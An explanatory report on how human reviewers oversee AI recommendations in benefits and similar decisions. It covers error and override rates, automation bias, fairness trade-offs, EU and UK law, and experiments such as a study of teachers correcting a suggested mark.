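# Human oversight and data literacy in AI-assisted decisions made under pressure

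## Human oversight, data literacy and agency: what the words mean and what the law expects

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person can examine, change or stop an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. Governments, banks, hospitals and employers rely on it when they hand part of a decision to software. It is also a common answer to the worry that the software treats some groups of people unfairly, on the reasoning that a trained person will review the recommendations and correct the unfair ones. Judging whether this happens requires evidence on how well people who understand data, but are short of time, catch the errors, and a clear idea of what "deciding" means once a machine has already produced an answer.

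In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits officer in a city council starts the day with 60 applications for housing support. Software has processed each file and attached a recommendation to pay or refuse, with a score between 0 and 1. The officer has seven hours, or seven minutes per file without interruptions. She is the reviewer, the person who receives an AI recommendation and decides whether to accept it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override.

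Suppose the software is wrong on 6 of the 60 files and the officer corrects 2 of them. Her catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer corrects, is one third. Suppose she also changes 3 of the 54 correct recommendations. Her wrongful override rate, the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer changes, is about 6%. After her review, the files contain 7 errors (4 she left uncorrected and 3 she introduced), one more than with the software alone. In general, if the software errs on a share *e* of files, and the reviewer has catch rate *c* and wrongful override rate *w*, review reduces errors only when *c* × *e* is larger than *w* × (1 − *e*). When the software errs on 10% of files, as it does here, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the wrongful override rate, and hers is six times. A study that reports only one of the two rates therefore cannot show whether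 review helped.

Each of the 4 errors she let through is a case of overreliance, which means accepting a recommendation that is wrong. Overreliance often results from automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than its reliability warrants, by following it when it is wrong or by missing what it does not flag. But overreliance does not prove automation bias, since a tired officer might have made the same 4 mistakes without the software. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even where following it would give better results. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs or preferences and rejecting it when it does not, as when an officer accepts refusals for young men without checking them but double-checks refusals for pensioners. This can create a disparity (a difference between groups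 in outcomes or error rates) even where the software has none.

### Where the person sits

The officer in this example approves each decision. Another council might let the software decide and employ someone to monitor it, stepping in when an alert appears or something looks odd. A third might have an analyst review monthly totals of refusals by district, age and appeal outcome, without opening individual files. Engineers and lawyers often call case-by-case approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop". All three councils could truthfully say that humans oversee the system.

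Each person can notice different things. The officer can learn that a claimant spent March in hospital, but she will rarely see a citywide pattern in 60 files. The monitor relies on alerts, so he or she misses any error that doesn't trigger one. The analyst can see that refusals in one district have doubled, but by then some tenants have missed their rent.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a review of legal and ethical writing on human oversight, identifies three reasons to think that oversight makes decisions fairer. First, a person may correct the system's bias and errors. Second, a person can be answerable in law, which software cannot. Third, a person can respond to someone's circumstances with empathy, as when a teacher learns that a failing student has a learning disability, or is caring for siblings, and extends the deadlines. The analyst with the monthly totals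 is probably best placed to find bias between groups but cannot offer this empathy, which is more the officer's strength. An organisation that wants both bias detection and empathy but hires only one of these people will have a gap that training cannot fill.

Corrêa and colleagues also describe police officers who review AI analyses of airline passenger records before deciding whom to investigate. If officers see only the passengers the system flags, they can clear an innocent traveller but cannot notice a dangerous one the system missed.

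### What a reviewer has to be able to do with data

Data literacy is the ability to read, question and draw sound conclusions from data, including rates, samples, error and missing information. In an officer's work, this means some fairly specific skills.

One data literacy skill is reading an error rate. Suppose a supplier advertises its fraud check as 95% accurate. Of 1,000 claims, 20 are fraudulent. The check flags 18 of these and 49 of the 980 honest claims, so it is right on 949 claims, or about 95%. But only 18 of the 67 flagged claims are fraudulent, so a flagged claimant is honest nearly three times in four. A check that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. An officer who takes "95% accurate" to mean that a flag is 95% likely to be right will greatly overestimate the chance of fraud in every flagged claim.

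She also has to ask whom the data leave out. If the software learned from the council's past decisions, its data do not include people who gave up halfway through the form. And if the council recorded a refusal as correct whenever nobody appealed, every refusal of a claimant who did not know how to appeal is recorded as correct.

A fraud score of 0.71 next to a name describes a group of claims, not the individual claimant. It means that roughly 71% of past claims with similar recorded features turned out to be fraudulent, provided somebody has checked the scores against outcomes. The score doesn't reflect facts the form doesn't ask for, such as a hospital stay that explains missing payslips. A claimant at 0.69 is practically the same as one at 0.71, even if a threshold at 0.70 separates them.

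AI literacy, a skill related to data literacy, is knowledge of what AI systems do, how they fail and how to check their output. The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, has a broader definition that covers the "skills, knowledge and understanding" people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (reprinted in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A training course could satisfy that definition without teaching base rates.

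Expertise in the job is different again. Three faults that might appear in the officer's queue show the difference. An AI-written summary mentions a payslip that is not in the file. Someone who knows that language models invent things will know to check for this. A fraud flag comes from a check that is wrong three times in four. Someone who can read an error rate will discount it. A recommendation counts a student grant as income when the council's rules exclude it. Only someone who knows the rules will see the mistake. Knowledge of one kind does not make up for a lack of another, so an officer with twenty years in housing support may still misread the fraud flag.

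### Two tests of fairness

Fairness is harder to define. Corrêa and colleagues counted five mentions of it in the 144 pages of the AI Act and found no definition in the binding text. The preamble links it to equal access, gender equality, cultural diversity and the absence of discriminatory impacts. Corrêa and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of fairness in the technical literature. Individual fairness means that people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, while group fairness compares whole groups. Group fairness has several versions, and two that sound alike can conflict.

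The table shows two groups of 100 applicants and two imaginary systems. In group A, 60 people are entitled to the benefit; in group B, 40 are.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| System 1: approved | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| System 1: entitled people refused | 10 of 60 (17%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| System 1: unentitled people approved | 0 of 40 (0%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
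| System 2: approved | 58 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| System 2: entitled people refused | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| System 2: unentitled people approved | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

System 1 passes the test of equal approval rates but fails the test of equal error rates, because all the people it wrongly refuses are in group A. System 2 makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups but approves the groups at different rates.

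Better engineering does not remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that is entitled, *f* is the rate of wrongful refusal among entitled people and *u* is the rate of wrongful approval among the rest, the group's approval rate is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*u*. When *f* and *u* are the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by the gap in *p* multiplied by (1 − *f* − *u*). For System 2 that is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points. The approval rates are then equal only if the two groups contain the same share of entitled people or if *f* and *u* add up to 1. In the second case the system is useless, because it approves entitled and unentitled people at the same rate.

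Someone therefore has to choose between equal error rates and equal approval rates. For a benefit whose rules fix who is entitled, equal error rates seem the more natural test, because equal approval rates can require the office to refuse people whom the law says it should pay. But the office knows who was entitled only from its own records, and if past officers investigated group B more harshly, the error rates will reflect that. Equal approval rates don't depend on such records, which is much of their appeal where the right answer is disputed, as in hiring. The AI Act does not settle the choice. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that it contains no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable.

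Both tests need totals across applicants, so the officer cannot run them from a single file, but the analyst can if given the applicants' group membership and eventual outcomes.

### Agency and control

Human agency is a person's ability to form their own judgement, act on it and answer for it. The officer can lose any of these abilities while keeping her job title. If the screen shows "refuse" before she opens the file, she may never form her own view. If an override needs a signature from a manager who dislikes overrides, she may keep her view to herself. If a claimant asks why and she can point only to the score, she cannot answer for the decision in a way that would satisfy the claimant.

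Meaningful human control is a related idea that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the fear was that machines would kill people and nobody would be responsible. Its best-known analysis, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

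"System" here includes the people and procedures around the software. Suppose the council wants illness to excuse a missing payslip. If the software has no field for illness and the officer has no time to read the doctor's letter, a claimant's illness cannot change the outcome, and tracking fails. If the supplier set the refusal threshold, the council bought the product without asking about it, and the officer has never heard of it, tracing may fail too, even though her name is on every refusal.

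Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. A fully automated system might satisfy both if a head of department understood it, set its threshold for good reasons and could change it. So meaningful human control can exist while the officer has almost no agency, and her signature doesn't show that either is present. This matters for the accountability argument above because, as Corrêa and colleagues note, oversight makes it easier to place liability on particular overseers. If the overseer could not understand or affect the outcome, the council has found someone to blame without meeting the tracing condition.

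### What the law expects

European data protection law has dealt with human oversight for longer than AI law has. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Because the right covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation that puts an employee at the end of the process can argue that Article 22 does not apply.

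The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that escape route in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This applies even if a person at the lender is involved, as long as the score in effect settles the matter. The case involved two separate companies, so it does not directly decide what happens when a council officer relies on a score from the council's own software, though the reasoning suggests that such a score might also count as an automated decision. Corrêa and colleagues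 see a link between meaningful human intervention and fairness in this ruling and in an earlier one on airline passenger data.

On 1 July the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process and that disagreement over its content had delayed a vote due on 29 June.

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision comes from profiling. Organisations may now take many significant decisions without such involvement if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the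 result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A significant decision that uses such data cannot be solely automated without either explicit consent or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. A decision about a disability benefit can therefore be unlawful if the officer is not meaningfully involved.

The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers may do so by regulations that Parliament must approve. Section 80 gives some idea of how much human involvement is intended. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes an *opportunity* for a person to accept, reject or influence it, whereas everyone else has to show involvement. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from London's local-government innovation office and a law firm, puts the standard more plainly,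 saying that review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely, meaningful and competent. The Act sets no minimum review time, so seven minutes a file may or may not meet that standard.

The EU's AI Act instead places duties on the organisations that make and use "high-risk" systems. The European Commission expected this class to include 5–15% of AI systems on the market, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. It includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The software company is the "provider" and the council is the "deployer".

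Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, including algorithm aversion.

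Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload and working conditions, which also contribute to the bias. They add that providers may treat the duty as a matter of posting a notice. If providers do more, the exclusive focus on automation bias gives them a reason to design for too many overrides rather than too few, which would reduce overreliance but increase the rate of wrongful overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the legislator may have accepted this trade-off, preferring some human error to a quiet transfer of power to the machine.

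The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text of that provision, sets out the deployer's duties. The council must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them as needed. It must tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 26 does not mention time. One could read it into "support", but a council could also point to the paragraph that preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

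Article 4, on AI literacy, covers AI systems generally, not just high-risk ones. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) traces how it changed. From 2 February 2025, providers and deployers had to do what they could to bring their staff up to "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change and adds that no one has to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy in any individual. Its preamble cites the burden on organisations, especially smaller ones. Neither version of Article 4 mentions data literacy.

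The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, although it lets the Commission limit Article 14 for AI in certain products that equivalent safety law already covers. It postponed both articles from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses, which includes benefits. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. Oddly, this means the weaker duty, to support literacy in general, already applies, while the stronger duty, to put competent and trained people in charge of high-risk systems, is more than a year away.

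A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A council that installs its benefits software before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it until August 2030 before Article 26 sets any requirement for the officer's training.

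## Why a reviewer who understands data can still approve unfair decisions

A reviewer who can tell that a recommendation is doubtful may still be unable or unwilling to stop it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She must have *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. She must have *self-control*, the ability to choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. And she must have *fitting intentions*, which here means wanting to reduce the risk. On this account, she is morally responsible for the decisions that get through if and only if she meets the first three conditions,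 regardless of whether she signed them.

Data literacy mainly helps a reviewer understand a system's output. It lets a benefits officer see that a fraud flag is probably wrong, or that a score of 0.71 describes a group of claims rather than the one she is reviewing, but it does not give her the power to pay the claim.

Suppose a reviewer's override needs her manager's signature, and the manager never signs. Sterz and colleagues call such an override a pseudo-option, because choosing it changes nothing. If the manager signs but complains, the option is unattractive but real, and the reviewer keeps her causal power. However, her intentions may suffer because she has learned what her employer would prefer.

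Conflicting duties can also weaken a reviewer's intention to prevent unfair decisions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she cannot do both. An officer with a target of 60 files a day faces a similar conflict. Requiring her to explain her decisions may make her more attentive, but if every override requires a report and she doubts she could justify the override, she may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong.

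Self-control can fail in more ordinary ways. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) mentions fatigue and drunkenness. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds threats, because a person acting under threat is carrying out someone else's decision.

Sterz and colleagues also chart which influences help or harm each condition. Time pressure harms causal power and epistemic access, while exhaustion harms every condition except causal power. A rushed officer can therefore lose epistemic access, which her data literacy should secure, because she knows how to question a score but has no time to open the file behind it. Training could in principle help with all four conditions, for instance by teaching people to notice when their attention slips, but a course on rates and samples doesn't teach that. The chart rests mostly on argument, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that parts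 of it need considerable empirical research.

They find that Article 14 of the AI Act has counterparts for causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but hardly any for fitting intentions, because the law deals with actions rather than motives. Nothing in Article 14 stops an employer from rewarding speed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a later framework from a larger group, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list available time among the organisational conditions for oversight. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

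### What the minutes buy

Time limits what data literacy can do. The following example uses invented numbers, and a later section covers the measured effects of time pressure. Suppose the officer can review a file in two ways. In a full check, she opens the documents and recalculates the claimant's income, which takes 12 minutes and catches 80% of errors. A glance takes 2 minutes and catches 10%. If she has an average of *m* minutes per file and fully checks a share *f* of the files, then 12*f* + 2(1 − *f*) = *m*, so *f* = (*m* − 2)/10. Her catch rate is 0.8*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*).

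Now suppose that training in data literacy raises the success of a full check to 95% and does nothing for a glance.

| Minutes per file | Files fully checked | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 24% | 27% |
| 7 | 50% | 45% | 53% |
| 8 | 60% | 52% | 61% |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 95% |

Training adds 3 percentage points at 4 minutes per file and 9 points at 8 minutes. Without training, each extra minute per file between 4 and 8 minutes adds 7 points. At 4 minutes, training therefore adds about as much as 26 more seconds per file would.

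The model leaves out wrongful overrides. For an officer's review to help overall, her catch rate must be more than nine times her wrongful override rate. If she catches 24% of wrong recommendations, she must change fewer than 2.7% of correct ones. Data literacy may help in a way the table doesn't show, if it stops her from changing correct recommendations.

The model also assumes that she picks files for a full check at random. Suppose instead that she could pick the fifth of the files that contains half of the errors. At 4 minutes per file, her catch rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 45%, the same as that of a colleague who chooses at random and has 7 minutes per file. Choosing files this way is probably the most promising use of data literacy under pressure, but it works only if the risky files differ from the rest in some way she can see at a glance.

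An agency with enough money can give reviewers more time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments, varied the time needed to check an AI flag from 2.5 to 10 minutes. This changed the cost of review but not which errors reviewers could correct, because the simulated agencies paid for whatever time the checks took. An office with a fixed number of staff completes fewer checks when each one takes longer.

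Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain why even a conscientious reviewer might check less as the pile grows. In their model, each minute spent on one task delays all the tasks behind it. The reviewer takes a quick look, estimates the probability that the AI's output is wrong, and checks it only if that probability exceeds

θ / (*κK*)

where θ is the cost of holding up the queue, *κ* is the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes.

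In one of the model's calculations, risky outputs become more common while the number of incoming tasks stays the same. Reviewing them takes longer, congestion rises, and the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. The reviewer now passes an output with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, even though wrong outputs have become more common. More skill lowers the threshold, but if the cost of congestion stayed at its new level, skill would have to triple to bring the threshold back to 11%. The model includes no cognitive bias, so a warning about automation bias would not change the result.

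Bartolucci and Vivo include harm to customers in *K*, but an office that counts only its own costs loses nothing from a wrongful refusal that nobody appeals. If its staff can guess who is unlikely to appeal, they will check those claimants less. If those claimants mostly belong to one group, the catch rate will differ between groups even if the officer isn't prejudiced.

### How review can widen a gap

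Suppose the software wrongly refuses 10% of entitled applicants in group A and 20% in group B. If the officer catches 24% of these errors in both groups, the rates fall to 7.6% and 15.2%. Both groups are better off and the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 7.6, but an entitled person in group B is still twice as likely to be wrongly refused. If she catches 40% of the errors in group A and 10% in group B, the rates become 6% and 18%. Both groups are again better off, but the gap has grown to 12 points and the ratio to three to one. Later sections give the evidence for selective adherence, which could produce this pattern.

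To equalise the two rates while catching 24% of the errors in group A, she would have to catch 62% in group B. In the time-budget model, this would take more than nine minutes per file for group B, compared with four for group A. She would also have to know each applicant's group and decide to treat the groups differently, which is hardly a choice that is hers to make alone.

She probably won't know that there is a gap. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates of wrongful refusal, the number of entitled applicants needed in each group is roughly

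*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level. (The constant 7.85 follows from those two percentages.) For rates of 10% and 20% this gives about 200 people per group.

If 30 of her 60 daily files come from each group, and the shares of entitled people are 60% and 40% as in the earlier table, she sees 18 entitled applicants from group A and 12 from group B. On average the software wrongly refuses 1.8 of those from group A and 2.4 of those from group B, so nothing in a day's work would strike her as odd. She would need about 17 working days to see 200 entitled people from group B, and she would also need to know who had really been entitled, which the office may learn months later or never. For a gap between 10% and 12%, she would need to see about 3,800 entitled people from each group.

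Gaube and colleagues therefore treat group fairness as something to check in aggregate data, which is work for the analyst who has the monthly totals rather than for the officer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that genuine monitoring may provide better oversight than perfunctory approval of each case.

### One score, two verdicts

Even with good totals, the officer and her council could disagree about whether the software is fair. Equal approval rates can conflict with equal error rates, as the previous section showed. A data-literate officer might instead test whether a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but equal reliability can also conflict with equal error rates.

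The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to show that both claims could be true.

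Her argument rests on an identity. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its high-risk ratings that turn out to be right. Let FPR (false positive rate) be the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk, and FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders whom it rates low-risk. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

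In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the PPV were 60% and the FNR 30% in both groups, the false positive rate would be 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. When *p* differs between groups, at least one of the PPV, the FNR and the false positive rate must also differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three demands:

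- A score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance in each group.
- People who will reoffend should get the same average score in each group.
- People who won't reoffend should also get the same average score in each group.

A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. It can approximately meet them only if one of those conditions is nearly true. Both results are theorems and still hold. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that theirs applies to human judges as much as to algorithms, so replacing the software with a panel of officers would not avoid the problem.

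The conflict matters for the officer because she wants to know how likely the flag in front of her is to be right, which is the predictive value, while an honest claimant wants to know how often the office flags honest people like him, which is the false positive rate. She can correctly conclude from the supplier's report that flags are equally reliable in both groups and still approve decisions that fall more heavily on honest people in one of them. If she overrides flags in that group, she may spare honest claimants, but she will either miss more fraud there or change what a flag means.

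Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one definition of fairness over another. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The council must decide which errors matter most, and statistical training can clarify that choice but not settle it.

### When it is reasonable to defer

An officer who accepts most recommendations may be right to do so. Suppose the software is right on 90% of files, she is right on 80% when she works alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 26% of files, with the software right on 18% and the officer right on 8%. If she knows nothing else about a disputed file, the software has a 69% chance of being right. Following it gives it no more weight than its reliability warrants, so doing so is not automation bias.

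Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers a stronger version of this argument, that the output of a system with a better track record should *replace* the user's own reasons because mixing in weaker reasons lowers accuracy. Lange rejects this view because the output may not reflect everything the user knows, though the system's success encourages her to assume that it does. And if she replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output, she has nothing to check it against.

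One proposal is that the reviewer treat the system's output as one strong reason among her own. She would defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider deference when nobody has validated the system for this kind of question, when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or when she has evidence that the system plausibly did not use.

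These exceptions seem right, but a rushed officer will struggle to use them. A letter about a hospital stay is evidence the software did not consider, but she has to open the file to find it. Systematic bias shows up only in totals across many files. Suppose the software is right on 90% of all files but only 75% of those from one district. When she and the software disagree about a file from that district, she is right 57% of the time and should trust her own judgment, but if she has only the 90% figure, she will keep deferring to the software.

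The error rate also affects how much checking is worth doing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example in which finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time. Checking is then worthwhile if the system errs on more than about 0.85% of cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than this takes 352 audited cases with no errors.

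When a system errs often, as the council's does, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each case. Once the errors she misses are counted, though, the net loss to everyone is 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor causes a net loss of only 7 minutes. This is an argument for data literacy, since misreading "95% accurate" can lead to this kind of excessive trust. But the officer, unlike Lijo's reviewer, can't decide how long to check.

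### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring a reviewer can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

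He found two flaws. The first is that most evidence suggested people could not do what the policies asked of them. Later sections test this finding against newer studies. He also gives a reason to expect failure. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves. He thinks more training cannot remove that difficulty.

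The second flaw is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. There is no reason to use a score that may not change a sentence, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

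Oversight also gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks responsibility belonged mainly with the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to put the system into use. In some cases Green would object even to perfect reviewers, because a tool for unjust surveillance is still unjust when it is accurate, and good quality control makes it harder to argue against having the tool.

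His alternative is institutional oversight, which starts before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency must show in writing that using the algorithm does not cross a "red line", such as violating basic rights. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone should decide. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may assist only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

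Any plan for human review needs evidence too, first from laboratory experiments with laypeople and then from experiments with practitioners. The agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

This puts responsibility on the people who can refuse to buy the software. It would also make the council test how often the officer catches errors before relying on her to catch them, though the test would have to match her workload. If reviewers get 12 minutes per file in the laboratory but only 4 in the office, the council will approve a level of checking that it never gets. Green himself calls public participation in such decisions an open challenge.

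Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic about reviewers. They read the evidence as mixed, cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before defining what would make it effective. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. Green would presume that oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise, which seems safer when the person harmed by a mistake is a tenant.

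### What individual review can still do

Green does not want to remove people from decisions altogether, and he gives many of the reasons for keeping them. Public officials need discretion because no one can write rules in advance for every situation. He also observes that a right to human intervention after a decision mainly helps people with the means and knowledge to use it. A reviewer who reads the file before a refusal goes out can help someone who would never have appealed.

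The benefit depends on how the council uses her time. If the software recommends refusal on 30 of her 60 daily files, she could spend 360 of her 420 minutes fully checking every refusal and the remaining 60 glancing at every approval. In the illustrative model, she would catch 80% of wrongful refusals, compared with 45% if she spread her full checks at random. Wrongful refusal rates of 10% and 20% would fall to 2% and 4%. One group's rate would still be twice the other's, but the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 2. Literacy training would then have its full effect, cutting the rates further to 0.5% and 1%.

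Sterz and colleagues include this kind of preselection among the design features that can help oversight. But she would then catch only 10% of wrongful approvals, so the council would have to accept paying more people money they are not due. An officer cannot properly make that decision on her own, however well she understands the data.

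## Experiments on deference to algorithmic recommendations

The previous section used invented catch rates. Experiments can measure real ones because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong, usually having planted the errors themselves.

### How researchers measure automation bias

The method comes from aviation research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid missed the event far more often than students without it (errors of omission). Students with the aid also followed its prompts when the gauges contradicted them (errors of commission).

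A benefits officer makes an error of commission if she follows the software's advice to refuse a claim even though the payslips in the file show that the claimant qualifies. She makes an error of omission if the software fails to flag a forged bank statement and she never looks at the statement. The newer experiments below mostly test errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about what reviewers overlook when the software flags nothing.

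To show automation bias, an experiment needs comparison groups as well as a count of errors. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing a claim and 45% of officers refuse it. If 30% of officers working without software also refuse it, the recommendation accounts for only 15 percentage points. Suppose a third group sees the same wrong recommendation but believes it came from a colleague, and 43% refuse. Then 13 of the 15 points come from having advice at all, and only 2 from the advice coming from a machine.

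A council deciding whether to buy the software needs a comparison between officers who use it and officers who don't. Testing whether people trust machines more than colleagues requires comparing how they respond to algorithmic and human advice. Researchers also need to know how much weight the advice deserved, which is easiest to judge when the correct answer is clear.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

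In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to grade a piece of student work. Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The suggestion was three points off in both versions, and a teacher could discover this by counting the correct answers.

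The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a human colleague or to an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, "human" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
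| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label than with the colleague label, so students who had been unfairly marked down by the same amount ended up worse off if the suggestion was attributed to an AI. The 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age, education and county. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

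The AI label made no significant difference when the suggested mark was too lenient, but this result is less precise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both versions together provides better evidence for the asymmetry, because the label's effect differed significantly between suggestions that were too harsh and those that were too lenient.

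Teachers only partly corrected the suggested mark in the harsh version. If they had all left it unchanged, the average gap would have been 3 points. They closed about half of that gap under either label, although the task only required them to count to four. There was no unaided group, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap the suggested mark caused.

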